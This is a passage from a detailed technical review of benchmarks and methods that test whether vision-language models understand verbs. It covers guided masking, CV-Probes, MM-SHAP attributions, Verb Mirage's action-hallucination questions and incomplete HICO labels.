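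A stricter version would keep the sentence and change the photograph. Beňová and colleagues used only the true pairs, because hiding the verb in a foil pair produces the same sentence. The photograph is different, though, so the right answer changes too. For the girl on the grass, one could test whether

$$\log\frac{P(\text{lies}\mid I_{\text{lie}})}{P(\text{sits}\mid I_{\text{lie}})}>\log\frac{P(\text{lies}\mid I_{\text{sit}})}{P(\text{sits}\mid I_{\text{sit}})}$$

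where $I_{\text{lie}}$ and $I_{\text{sit}}$ are the two photographs. A model that ignores the photograph gives the same value on both sides, however much it prefers one verb. Other differences between the photographs could still produce the right result, as they can in SVO-Probes itself.

In the version published in 2025, Beňová and colleagues are slightly more cautious. They describe guided masking as "complementary" to matching, where they had earlier called it an alternative, and they say that "selected models" can predict the correct verb accurately. They still present this as a challenge to the conclusion that vision-language models fail when they have to understand verbs. However, it is weak evidence against that conclusion, because models can reach an accuracy of 60% or more from the caption alone.

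### A fair comparison without the image

Even the figure of 11 to 15 points may be too high. These models were trained on captions paired with pictures, so removing the picture may disrupt their predictions for reasons unrelated to the lost information.

Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) found evidence of this in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, an earlier study of the same four models and a fifth, VL-BERT. They used captioned photographs in which people had linked each phrase to the object it described. They hid a phrase, such as "girl", and measured how well the model predicted it with the full image, with the object's region removed, and with no image. They replaced the removed regions with an average of the features in the dataset, to keep the input close to what the models were trained on.

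They also trained BERT on the text of Conceptual Captions, without the pictures. This cut its average prediction error from 7.44 to 5.39 bits, so the probability it gave to the hidden words roughly quadrupled. The vision-language models generally did better than this caption-trained BERT when they had the image, but worse when they didn't. Part of the drop therefore came from the models being poor at working without a picture, and a text model trained on the same captions would be a fairer baseline. The BERT in Beňová and colleagues' table had no such training. A caption-trained one might beat the 60% to 63% that the four models scored without the image, and the visual contribution would then be smaller.

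Haley, Goldwater and Ponti (2024), in *A Grounded Typology of Word Classes*, built this kind of baseline for PaliGemma, a newer model that writes captions. They measured how much the image $I$ raises the probability of each word $w_t$, given the words before it:

$$g(w_t)=\log p(w_t\mid I,w_{<t})-\log p(w_t\mid w_{<t})$$

The first term comes from PaliGemma after extra training on captioned images. The second comes from the same starting model trained on those captions alone. Leaving out the image without this training wouldn't work, because PaliGemma's language part "behaves degenerately" without one. A language model unfamiliar with captions would also underestimate the words' probabilities, which would exaggerate what the image adds.

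Across 30 languages, the image helped most with nouns, then adjectives, then verbs. Haley and colleagues warn that still images may understate how much verbs depend on what people see, since verbs usually describe events. This problem may be worse for some verbs than others. In *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a model on pictures from before and after an action, which helped more with verbs that describe a result, such as "open", than with verbs that describe a manner of moving.

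An experiment with LXMERT supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Data Efficient Masked Language Modeling for Vision and Language*, hid words in the model's validation data and also counted a prediction as correct if the hidden word was among the top five guesses. For content words of all kinds, accuracy fell from 76% to 56% without the image. For punctuation and words such as "the", it fell only from 98% to 96%. The 20-point loss for content words is larger than LXMERT's loss for verbs on either of Beňová and colleagues' datasets, but the texts are too different for a close comparison. Predictions of words for objects depended most on the image. For "A person performs a stunt jump on a ___", the model's first guess was "motorcycle" with the image and "building" without it.

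Researchers now make similar comparisons with generative models. *BTS* (2026) describes a method that removes the image from the input of a model such as LLaVA-1.5, keeps the question and the answer so far, and treats the resulting probabilities as the model's language prior. This requires only one extra text-only pass for each word. PaliGemma's behaviour is a reason to check first that the model still works properly without an image. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) found that text contributed more than the image in every generative model and task they examined.

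### What guided masking does better

Despite these problems, guided masking avoids several weaknesses of foil tests. It needs only true captions, so nobody has to find a wrong verb and check that it is wrong. It also resembles one of the models' training tasks, which was to fill in hidden words, including verbs. The models were also trained to match captions to images, but that training rarely included captions with only the verb wrong.

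Acceptance bias can't affect the result either, because the task doesn't require a "match" or "no match" answer. The guesses for a hidden verb are also more informative than a yes-or-no answer. If a model predicts "resting" for a girl lying on grass, the top-five rule may count this as a failure, but a person reading the list can see that the guess was close.

The method only works for models that can fill in hidden words, so it can't test CLIP. The rest of the caption can also give away the verb. With a text-only baseline trained on the same captions and a stricter rule than accepting any of the top five predictions, the method would be a good test of whether a photograph changes a model's predictions about the verb. It would still need a way to separate the effect of the action from that of everything else in the photograph.

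### Removing the person from the picture

Beňová and colleagues tried to make that separation by removing the person or animal performing the action. They identified the subject of the caption with a parser, then used WordNet to find the closest match among the labels that the object detector had given to regions of the photograph. As in their matching test, they blanked the region with that label and every region that overlapped it.

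The loss was 2 to 3 points on SVO-Probes and less than 2 on V-COCO. On SVO-Probes, this is only 15% to 22% of what each model lost without the image. Taken at face value, these results mean that most of the visual help came from parts of the picture that didn't touch the subject, such as the scenery. That would suggest that the models ground verbs poorly, since posture and movement are mostly visible in the subject's region.

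However, Beňová and colleagues acknowledge that the detector sometimes mislabels the subject, which causes the wrong region to be removed. Frank and colleagues found that such errors were common in a similar detector, whose top label matched the noun people had used in only 38% of cases. Many of its errors confused one kind of person with another, so the method might remove a bystander and leave the person performing the action.

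These errors can't be the whole explanation. The same removal made ViLBERT reject many more true captions in the matching test, so the removal must often have taken out something important. But even a correct removal can leave evidence of the action. A second person may be doing the same thing, or a ball in the air may show that someone has just kicked it. The detector also computes every region's features from a shared representation of the whole photograph, so neighbouring regions can carry traces of the missing one.

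Nouns show a similar pattern. When Frank and colleagues hid a phrase and removed the object it described from the image, the models' performance dropped much less than when they removed the whole image. The drop grew when they also removed regions that overlapped less with the object, which suggests that those regions had still given the models information about it. A small effect from removing one region is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores that region. Because the removed area often includes objects as well as the action, a large effect wouldn't prove that the model used the action.

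Blanking a region also creates a picture unlike any that the model learned from. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, argue that this makes the results unreliable, so they replace the photograph with a similar one. For example, they replaced an SVO-Probes picture of a puppy lying on grass with one of a goat lying on grass. They used such pairs to find which layers of BLIP and LLaVA mattered for answering a question about the picture. With swapped pictures, the middle layers appeared to matter, whereas with random noise, only the last layers did. The way a researcher alters the image can therefore change the conclusion. Swapping keeps the picture natural, but it brings back the problem that two photographs differ in more than one respect.

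### "Person" and "trail"

The attention-based relevance maps described earlier don't require removing any of the input. When LXMERT correctly rejected "The person ran on the trail" for a photograph of a man walking, its map gave the most weight to "person" and "trail". Beňová and colleagues take this as a sign that the model focused on those words and not on the wrong verb.

The evidence is mixed, however. In the image, the map gave most weight to the man's region, where one would look to see whether he was running. When Beňová and colleagues hid the verb in the true caption, LXMERT guessed "walking" first, at 66%. It may have had information about the action that the word map didn't reveal, or it may have learned that people in captions usually walk on trails, in which case it would make the same guess without the photograph.

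The map isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. It shows only contributions that supported the model's answer. Golovanevsky and colleagues also note that attention gives a plausible account of a prediction but not necessarily a faithful one. Beňová and colleagues had to inspect the maps by hand, which was not feasible for the whole dataset of more than 10,000 images.

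## Different verbs for similar scenes: sitting and begging

In most of the tests so far, only one of the two verbs can be true. A girl lying on grass, for example, is not sitting on it. But a woman sitting on a pavement with a cup in her hand may also be begging, in which case both verbs are true. *CV-Probes* (Beňová, Gregor and Gatt, 2024; revised 2025) builds a test from cases like this.

"Sit" is a physically grounded verb, since a visible posture is enough for it to apply. Whether "beg" applies also depends on what the woman wants from passersby and on the custom of holding out a cup for coins, which makes it socially grounded. Beňová and colleagues call verbs like "beg" context-dependent.

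They selected 27 such verbs from imSitu, including "baptize", "vote", "interrogate", "hitchhike", "pray" and "protest". The list also includes "chase", "race" and "exercise", although these describe movement at least as much as social convention.

### Building the pairs

1. For each verb, the researchers took five imSitu photographs. They turned imSitu's labels for who is doing what, and where, into sentences such as "A woman begs for money in the street". ChatGPT 3.5 corrected the grammar.
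2. Four volunteers per photograph described what they saw without using that verb or interpreting the scene. One wrote "A woman sits in the street with a glass in her hand".
3. The researchers used these plain descriptions as search queries. CLIP retrieved similar pictures from LAION, a large collection of web images, and the researchers kept those that the "begs" caption did not fit.
4. They shortened the captions by hand, mostly to a subject, a verb and an object, so that models could not rely on phrases such as "in the street".

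The revised dataset has 117 pairs with context-dependent captions and 171 with plain ones. Below, "begs" and "sits" stand for all the verbs of each kind. The correct answers are:

| | "Begs" caption | "Sits" caption |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of begging | Match | Match |
| Similar photograph of sitting | No match | Match |

The bottom left cell is decisive because it is the only one where a model has to reject the caption. A model that always answered "match" would get every other cell right.

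The captions don't isolate the verb completely. One simplified pair is "A woman begs for money" and "A woman holds a cup". A model could reject the first caption for a photograph of someone only sitting because no money is visible, whether or not it can recognize begging.

### Accuracy with the simplified captions

In the revised version, Beňová and colleagues report these results for the decisive condition:

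| | Correctly rejected "begs" |
|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 91.2% |
| Human judges | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 43.6% |
| FLAVA | 12.9% |

The human score is a useful check on the labels. People accepted the "begs" caption for about one in five of the photographs that the researchers had selected because the caption didn't fit. Some of these photographs are probably ambiguous, since a picture doesn't always show what someone intends. GPT-4o's average is almost the same as the human average, although the model and the people may have made errors on different items.

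BLIP-2 accepts only 37% to 47% of the true captions for the begging photographs, so part of its 91.2% score comes from a general tendency to reject captions. The score therefore doesn't show that it recognises begging better than people do. Other models have the same tendency. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) found that the generative model BakLLaVA rejected every true caption from VALSE when it judged captions one at a time. When it could compare the caption with the foil, it chose correctly in 89% of the action replacement items.

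The 2024 version of CV-Probes gives results for all four conditions. Its scores differ from the revised ones by a few points (for example, it gives 94.2% for BLIP-2 in the decisive condition). The last column adds $d'$, the measure of separation used above for SVO-Probes, calculated from how often each model accepted "begs" for each of the two kinds of photograph.

| Model | Begging photo, "begs" | Begging photo, "sits" | Sitting photo, "begs" | Sitting photo, "sits" | Harmonic mean | $d'$ for "begs" |
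|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 77.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 86.1 | 77.2 | 1.8 |
| BLIP-2 | 53.0 | 40.1 | 94.2 | 59.9 | 56.3 | 1.6 |
| ALBEF | 60.7 | 57.6 | 77.9 | 80.8 | 67.7 | 1.0 |
| FLAVA | 97.4 | 100.0 | 16.9 | 95.9 | 44.4 | 1.0 |
| LXMERT | 45.3 | 62.2 | 75.6 | 54.7 | 57.4 | 0.6 |

A plain average would put FLAVA (77.6%) about level with BLIP (78.2%), because "match" is the right answer in three of the four conditions. The harmonic mean drops sharply if any of the four scores is low, so it reveals FLAVA's bias towards answering "match". But it also makes FLAVA look much worse than ALBEF, even though the two separate begging from sitting equally well as measured by $d'$. Beňová and colleagues suggest that FLAVA accepts too much because, unlike ALBEF, BLIP and BLIP-2, it was not trained on specially chosen hard mismatches.

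A general tendency to refuse can't fully explain BLIP-2's result, because in the 2024 figures the model accepted "begs" for 53% of the begging photographs and only 6% of the others. The revised figures imply a somewhat smaller $d'$, between 1.0 and 1.3.

ALBEF, BLIP and BLIP-2 accepted "sits" about 20 percentage points more often for the sitting photographs than for the begging ones, though the verb is true of both. The search in step 3 may explain the gap, because it looked for pictures that fit the plain description especially well. The models' training captions may also contribute, because people chose what to write in them, and someone captioning a photograph of a beggar would probably mention the begging.

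Shortening the captions reduced BLIP-2's acceptance of true "sits" captions for the sitting photographs from 81% to 60%, a surprisingly large drop. The shorter captions were still true and kept their verbs, so many of the original matches must have depended partly on the removed phrases.

With 171 items, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about six points either way. Each verb has only four or five begging-type photographs, too few to compare "beg" with "vote". All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

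### How MM-SHAP divides up a decision

Accuracy doesn't show whether the verb affected the answer. Beňová and colleagues therefore used MM-SHAP (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022), which gives each word and image patch a share of the model's match score.

The method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a reward fairly among players who earned it together. Imagine hiding the whole caption and image, then revealing the pieces one by one in random order. When "begs" appears, the match score may rise or fall. The average change over all possible orders is the Shapley value of "begs". For piece $j$ out of $n$,

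$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all pieces, $S$ is a set of pieces already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the model's score when it receives only those pieces. The bracketed term is the change in score from adding piece $j$, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the pieces in $S$ come before $j$. The pieces' values add up to the difference between the score for the full input and the score with everything hidden.

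A typical caption and image come to about 40 pieces, which can form roughly a trillion sets, so Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the values from 81 random sets. They hide a word by replacing it with a mask marker and a patch by turning it black. This method has the same weakness as other blanking experiments, because it gives the model unfamiliar inputs.

To compare text with image, they add up the sizes of the values and ignore the signs:

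$$\text{T-SHAP}=\frac{\sum_{\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{\text{text}}|\phi_j|+\sum_{\text{image}}|\phi_j|}$$

The verb's share of the text is likewise $|\phi_{\text{verb}}|$ divided by the sum of $|\phi|$ over all the words. Parcalabescu and Frank prefer this to measuring how far accuracy falls without the image. A model that correctly rejects a false caption will often reject it with a blank image too, so its accuracy would not fall and the image would seem to have played no part.

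### What happened to the verb

Beňová and colleagues applied MM-SHAP to 50 samples with simplified captions. When BLIP-2 correctly rejected "begs" for a photograph that showed sitting, the verb's average value was −0.01, and its share of the text was 14%. For BLIP, the average was 0.02 when it correctly rejected the caption and 0.23 when it wrongly accepted it. The researchers conclude that the verb played no significant role in BLIP-2's decisions in this condition, and that the models struggle to ground both kinds of verb.

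They also note that the text made up 70% to 88% of BLIP's total, and suggest that BLIP may rely almost entirely on text. But BLIP accepted "begs" captions for 78% of the begging photographs and only 16% of the sitting ones. The captions were of the same kind in both conditions, so much of the difference must have come from the photographs. A model with a high text share can evidently still use the image.

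A better question is whether the verb's value changes with the photograph. The next table estimates this by combining the published values for accepted and rejected captions, weighted by how often each model accepted them:

| Model | Value of the "begs" verb, begging photo | Value of the "begs" verb, sitting photo |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| ALBEF | 0.01 | −0.03 |
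| LXMERT | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| FLAVA | 0.12 | 0.15 |

For BLIP and BLIP-2, "begs" raises the match score considerably when the photograph shows begging and hardly at all when it doesn't. A model that grounds the verb should show this pattern, although other differences between the photographs could also produce it. The near-zero value for BLIP-2 therefore looks more like evidence for grounding than against it. For FLAVA, the verb raises the score about equally in both cases, which supports the researchers' criticism of that model. These estimates are rough. BLIP-2 accepted so few false captions that its average for them probably comes from about three examples at most.

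A verb's average contribution can also be small because large positive and negative effects cancel out. In BLIP's correct rejections, the verb contributed only 0.02 on average but made up 25% of the text contributions, so it must have raised the score in some items and lowered it in others. That 25% is more than the 20% each word would get from an equal split in a five-word caption such as "A woman begs for money".

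Shapley values also divide up effects that depend on two pieces together, which can make each piece look less important than it is. *Shapley Sets* (2023) illustrates this with the function

$$f=x_1+2x_2x_3$$

Suppose $x_2$ is the verb and $x_3$ is the patch with the outstretched hand, and each variable is 1 when its piece is visible and 0 when it is hidden. The full score is 3, and each piece gets a Shapley value of 1. But hiding the verb would lower the score by 2, because the hand adds to the score only when the verb is visible, while hiding $x_1$ would lower it by only 1. Grounding a verb means using the word and the image together in this way, so the method probably understates grounding.

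In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove a stronger result for simple yes-or-no classifiers. An input that helps determine the answer can have a Shapley value of exactly zero, and an input that makes no difference to the answer can have a value above zero. So a large share doesn't prove that a model used the verb, either.

Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, measure the joint effect directly. For a word $j$ and an image patch $i$, they average

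$$v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

over random sets $S$ of other pieces. The result is positive if the word and the patch raise the score more together than they do separately. In the example above, it would be 2 for the verb and the hand, and zero for any other pair. Their published examples of matching captions to images concern objects, such as a banana, but the same calculation would suit "begs" and an outstretched hand.

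### Which kinds of verb are hard?

CV-Probes is too small to rank verbs, but SVO-Probes is large enough to compare groups of them. In 2023, Castro and colleagues used existing dictionaries to sort the words into groups, then compared the gap between CLIP's scores for the right and wrong photographs across those groups.

For verbs, they relied mainly on the classes of the linguist Beth Levin, who grouped 3,024 English verbs by meaning and by the sentence patterns they allow. If the caption's verb was the word that differed, they compared the average gap for items in a class with the average for items outside it. They kept differences that passed a significance test at the 5% level. These are the verb results they highlight:

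| Verb or class | Difference in the gap | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Wash" | +0.035 | – |
| "Floss" verbs | +0.030 | wash, brush, shave |
| "Dress" verbs | +0.027 | exercise, bathe, dress |
| "Wipe" verbs | +0.022 | wear, sweep, trim, rub |
| "Admire" verbs | −0.017 | stand, enjoy, admire, support |
| "Pedal" verbs | −0.018 | ride, drive, fly, sail, cruise |
| "Ride" | −0.027 | – |

Washing and shaving usually involve water, a basin or a razor, which may be missing from the wrong photograph. With "ride", the bicycle or horse is often the object in the caption and so appears in both photographs, and the model has to distinguish a person on it from a person beside it. If this is the reason, CLIP does better on a verb when the action involves objects that the wrong photograph lacks. The pattern fits the noun shortcut, but nobody has tested it on these items.

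The "admire" class may score low because it includes a physical verb, "stand", rather than because verbs about attitudes are hard. "Stand" is presumably in the class because of sentences like "I can't stand him", but in a photograph it nearly always describes a posture. Castro and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the different meanings of a word. "Exercise" among the dressing verbs and "wear" among the wiping verbs show the same problem.

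Some of the class effects may also be due to chance. Levin's system has 48 broad and 192 narrower classes, so about 12 of the 240 would pass a 5% test even if none had any effect. The comparison group seems to include noun foils, which are easier for CLIP. If so, verb classes would tend to look hard simply because they contain verbs. That makes the grooming result more convincing and the "ride" result less so.

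In the 2021 SVO-Probes study, "celebrate" and "congratulate" were among the easiest verbs, so these findings don't show that socially grounded verbs are harder in general. "Celebrate" is also one of the 27 verbs in CV-Probes, but there the wrong photograph resembles the right one, so a model is less likely to be able to pick the right one by spotting balloons or a crowd. Purely physical verbs can also be hard when the scenes are closely matched, as CompoSET showed with changes of pose.

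### Is begging a matter of vision or of social knowledge?

A model that accepts "begs" for a woman who is only sitting may not have detected the visual differences between sitting and begging, such as an outstretched hand or a glance at someone passing. It may also have detected these differences without connecting them to begging.

Distinguishing sitting from begging may depend on knowledge, because the two photographs share a posture and often a cup, so a model has to judge the person's purpose to tell them apart. This would explain why GPT-4o, which has a strong language model, scores close to people. *Verb Semantic Reasoning* offers some support from video. In its method, a language model breaks down the meaning of an action into simpler questions, and a vision-language model answers them about the video. This consistently improved accuracy at choosing the right description of an action,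 so the models must have been able to extract relevant visual information that they didn't use when judging the action directly.

Models also seem to miss the visual cues themselves. In *Spot the ball*, Balamurugan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked people and four models to work out where the ball was in sports images. People were right 20% to 34% of the time and the models at most 17%. People used the players' gaze and posture, while the models tended to guess near the centre of the image or near a player.

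Training on images with text may even make models worse at detecting such cues. In *SocialFusion*, Tahboub, Shi and colleagues (2025) used the image encoders of three vision-language models, before and after that training, to predict where a person in a photograph was looking. The average error was about 30% larger after the training for two of the encoders and 2% larger for the third. A model that can't detect where the woman is looking has less evidence that she is asking someone for money, even if its language part has learned a lot about begging.

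The two abilities can also depend on each other. In *Do the Details Help the Whole?*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 4B on images from a mobile robot to name what each person was doing, such as standing, and what a group was there for, such as waiting for a bus. The model scored 59.8 out of 100 on actions and 30.1 on purposes. It scored only 31.8 even on the 336 of 1,136 groups whose purpose a human or a strong model judged recoverable from the images, so unclear images explain little of the difficulty. Rare labels were a larger problem, with the model scoring 80.4 on "commuting" and zero on "discussing".

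Training the model to first write down each person's actions raised its score for purposes from 30.1 to 31.0. When Gan and colleagues instead trained it to write actions copied from another group with the same purpose, the score fell to 28.1. The copied actions suited the purpose but didn't describe the people in the image, so the benefit seems to depend on accurate visual detail. The benefit was small, though, and the same training lowered Qwen3-VL 4B's score.

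CV-Probes can't separate the two explanations, because it records only the final answer. A further test could do so by giving a language model a careful written description of each photograph that avoids the verb. If the language model judged "begs" correctly where the vision-language model had failed, the missing ability would more likely be visual. If it also failed, either it lacked the social knowledge or the description left out what people rely on. Giving human readers the same test would help show which.

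## Asking generative models whether an action is happening

In *Verb Mirage*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested generative models with about 47,000 yes-or-no questions and 16,600 multiple-choice questions about actions. They concluded that models that seldom report absent objects often report actions that aren't happening.

### Same object, different verb

The photographs come from the test set of HICO, whose labels pair a verb with one of 80 kinds of object, as in "hold cup". To make a question whose expected answer is "no", Wang and colleagues kept the object and picked a random verb that suits it but that HICO doesn't list for the photograph. For a photograph of someone holding a cup, a model might be asked "Is someone holding a cup?" and "Is someone washing a cup?" The expected answer is "no" for about two thirds of the questions.

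Each multiple-choice question offers one listed verb and three unlisted ones, all with the same object. A model could do well by favouring one letter, so the researchers used circular evaluation. This method repeats each question with the options rotated and gives credit only if the model answers correctly every time. Random guessing then scores less than 1% instead of 25%.

Both types of question also have a version that doesn't name the object, such as "Is someone eating something?"

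### High recall and low precision

Recall is the share of true actions that a model accepts, and precision is the share of its "yes" answers that are correct. If $H$ is the recall, $F$ is the share of false actions that the model accepts, and there are $r$ false questions for every true one, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{H}{H+rF}$$

The published scores imply that $r$ is just under 2. The next table covers the yes-or-no questions that name the object. Its last two columns are calculated from the published figures, and $d'$ again measures separation.

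| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False actions rejected | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM | 80.9 | 66.8 | 85.4 | 79 | 1.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 78.1 | 62.4 | 87.0 | 74 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 75.5 | 58.4 | 93.8 | 66 | 2.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 72.5 | 55.8 | 86.8 | 65 | 1.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 62.9 | 47.4 | 96.0 | 46 | 1.7 |
| Molmo | 59.2 | 44.9 | 96.6 | 40 | 1.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 52.2 | 41.0 | 97.4 | 29 | 1.4 |

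LLaVA-1.5 accepts nearly every true action, but it also accepts about 71% of the false ones. This acceptance bias puts three of the models below the 66.5% they would score by always answering "no". The bias varies among generative models. GPT-4o, for example, correctly rejected most of the "begs" captions in CV-Probes.

Precision somewhat exaggerates the problem because it depends on the mix of true and false questions. With equal numbers of each, Qwen2-VL's precision would rise from 58% to about 74%, even if its behaviour stayed the same. Accuracy is also flawed, because it favours models that answer "no" more often. Qwen2-VL ranks third on accuracy, although it is the best at separating true from false actions.

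LLaVA-1.5 answers poorly but ranks photographs fairly well. For each action, Wang and colleagues took the photographs that contained the right object and sorted them by the probability the model gave to "yes". They then measured mean average precision, which is high when the photographs that show the action come first. LLaVA-1.5 scored 68.4%, against 60.5% for a version of CLIP trained on HICO. The researchers conclude that poor calibration causes part of the problem. LLaVA-1.5 gives "yes" a higher probability for true actions than for false ones, but even for false actions it often rates "yes" as more probable than "no".

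If so, requiring a higher probability before accepting a "yes" might help more than the remedies they tried. The methods OPERA, VCD and Nullu reduce false reports of objects without retraining the model. VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 0.2 points, Nullu lowered it slightly, and OPERA lowered it by almost ten points. Adding "Pay attention to the verb in question" to the prompt made hardly any difference.

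The claim that models do much worse on verbs than on objects is based on a comparison with POPE, the set of questions about objects described earlier. Qwen2-VL has an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 88.4% on POPE and 71.9% on the verb questions. But the correct answer is "yes" for half of POPE's questions and only a third of the verb questions, and F1 falls when "yes" is the correct answer less often. With an equal mix, Qwen2-VL's F1 on verbs would be about 82%, and the gap would shrink from 16 points to about 6. The newer Qwen2.5-VL has an F1 of 73.8% on verbs before this correction.

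The researchers also tested GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but on only 100 randomly chosen questions. The two models' F1 scores on verbs were 62.7% and 67.7%, with a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, which is too wide to rank them against each other or distinguish them from most of the open models.

### Does naming the object help?

Multiple-choice accuracy fell for every model when the question didn't name the object:

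| Model | Object named | Object not named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 71.5 | 65.3 |
| MiniCPM | 66.4 | 60.8 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 63.9 | 62.6 |
| Molmo | 60.6 | 56.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.4 | 51.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 56.0 | 54.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 13.5 | 6.3 |

InstructBLIP's answers probably often changed when the options were reordered, which would explain why its scores are far below what chance would give in an ordinary four-option test.

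Wang and colleagues see the fall as a sign that the models rely heavily on objects. The yes-or-no results are less consistent. Without the object's name, accuracy changed by less than two points for five models, fell by 13 points for Molmo and rose by seven for LLaVA-1.5.

Even the multiple-choice result is weak evidence for the noun shortcut. All four options name the same object, so the noun alone can't identify the answer. The noun can still help through word statistics, since "riding a horse" is a more common phrase than "washing a horse", but the researchers report no text-only baseline to show how much. The noun would also help a model that grounds verbs properly, by indicating which of several objects the question is about.

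Leaving out the noun can also change the right answer. "Washing a cup" may be false while "washing something" is true, because someone in the picture is washing a plate. The published rule for choosing wrong options excludes only actions listed for the same object, so the test may still include some of these cases.

Leaving the object out of the question also doesn't stop a model from using the object in the picture. A model that infers "drinking" from the sight of a cup can do so whether or not the question mentions the cup. A test for this shortcut would have to use photographs that show the same object with different actions, or hide the object.

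In one experiment, the researchers chose photographs with a single, fairly small interaction and cropped them around it. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed. They take this to mean that models don't always recognise a verb even when the relevant area fills the picture. The result also suggests that the distant background contributed little to the correct answers, at least in these photographs.

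Multiple-choice questions are also limited because one of the verbs is always right. A model that would accept all four verbs can still pick the best one, so *Verb Mirage* needs its yes-or-no questions to reveal acceptance bias. *MoHallBench* (2026), a test with video clips, combines the two formats by adding the option "None of these", which is correct when the clip doesn't show the action.

### Noise, first-person views and crowded scenes

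To test how robust the answers were, Wang and colleagues added black and white specks to the photographs, giving each pixel a 75% chance of being affected. On multiple-choice questions that didn't name the object, MiniCPM's score fell from 60.8% to 40.5% and Qwen-VL-Chat's from 54.6% to 34.0%. LLaVA-1.5's score fell by only one point.

They also compared each model's answers before and after adding the noise, for questions about verbs and questions about objects in the same images. The answers about verbs changed more often. The researchers attribute this to the pixels containing little evidence for verbs, which is plausible, since a small change in the position of a hand can separate two actions. However, the models may have been less sure about the verb questions to begin with, and noise is more likely to change an uncertain answer. A fairer comparison would use verb and object questions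 that the models found equally hard in the clean images.

For first-person views, the researchers used CharadesEgo, a collection of indoor videos that show the same activity from a camera worn by the actor and from one facing the actor. True and false questions are equally common here, so chance accuracy is 50%.

| Model | First-person accuracy | Third-person accuracy | First-person recall | Third-person recall |
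|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 60.1 | 63.0 | 59.1 | 72.3 |
| MiniCPM | 59.4 | 62.0 | 46.8 | 46.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 57.1 | 60.6 | 36.8 | 46.2 |

Scores are about three points lower for the first-person view, a gap Wang and colleagues call substantial. The gap looks small for a view that hides the actor's face and most of the body, but scores this close to chance leave little room for a larger one.

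More surprisingly, MiniCPM and Qwen-VL-Chat have low recall on CharadesEgo. They accept fewer than half of the true actions, even in the third-person view, although both accepted over 85% on HICO. So a model's tendency to answer "yes" depends on the images and the questions.

Accuracy also fell on HICO photographs that showed crowds, partly hidden people or objects, or a large difference in size between the person and the object. Some of the actions in these photographs may be impossible for anyone to make out, so without human scores on the same photographs it's hard to know how much of the fall reflects a weakness of the models.

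### Verbs that the labels leave out

The yes-or-no results depend on HICO's labels being complete. If someone is washing a cup and HICO lists only "wash", the expected answer to "Is someone holding a cup?" may be "no", and a model that correctly answers "yes" is marked wrong.

The action labels in the HICO dataset seem to be less complete than its paper claims. *HICO* (Chao, Wang and colleagues, 2015) describes "an exhaustive labeling of co-occurring interactions" for an object category in each image. *CrossHOI-Bench* (Lei, Wang and Tan, 2025) examined 200 random test images from HICO-DET, a version of HICO that adds boxes around people and objects. In 24.5% of the images, at least one action was missing from the labels for a person and object that annotators had already marked. One image had the label "flip skateboard" but not "jump skateboard". Another 20.5% of the images had too little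 visual evidence to determine the action, or showed a moment that fitted two actions, such as catching and throwing a frisbee.

These are shares of images, so they don't give the error rate for questions in *Verb Mirage*. But if one in ten of its questions labeled false were actually true, and Qwen2-VL accepted these as often as other true actions, they would account for about 9 of the 34 percentage points of false actions that it accepts. For LLaVA-1.5, even an error rate of one in four would account for only about 24 of 71 points, so most of its acceptance bias would remain.

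Missing labels could also explain the results on rare and common verbs. Wang and colleagues found that models accepted absent common verbs more often than absent rare ones. In questions without an object, the common verbs were "hold", "ride", "sit on", "straddle" and "carry", which make up half of HICO's verb labels. The researchers conclude that models understand rare verbs less well. However, they compared only questions whose correct answer is "no", and on these the models did better with rare verbs. The models may have learned to expect common verbs whatever the picture shows. But annotators could also easily leave out "hold", because people hold most things that they wash, cut or read.

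The same doubt applies to a test in which the researchers combined the answers of three models. The combined answers were 5 points less accurate than the best single model when the question named the object, and less than one point more accurate when it didn't. The researchers infer that the models have similar biases. But the models would also appear to share an error if all three correctly detected the same unlabelled action.

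To avoid these problems, Lei and colleagues wrote four-option questions in which several options can be right and the model has to select all of them. Four people checked the wrong options, with an average agreement of 95% between pairs of checkers. The main set has 1,274 images. When the question was about everyone in the image, the results were:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 82.8 | 27.8 |
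| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 77.8 | 61.7 |
| InternVL3, 38B | 87.1 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-VL, 30B | 86.7 | 54.6 |

Qwen2-VL had 58% precision and 94% recall in *Verb Mirage*, but in this test it has high precision and very low recall. The images are harder and the labels are better, but the change of format is probably the main reason. A yes-or-no question about one action encourages the model to agree, whereas a list lets it select the most obvious action and stop. In 54% of a sample of 200 errors by Qwen2.5-VL, the model selected the most obvious action and missed another. For someone jumping with a surfboard in their hands, for example, it selected "jump" but not "hold".

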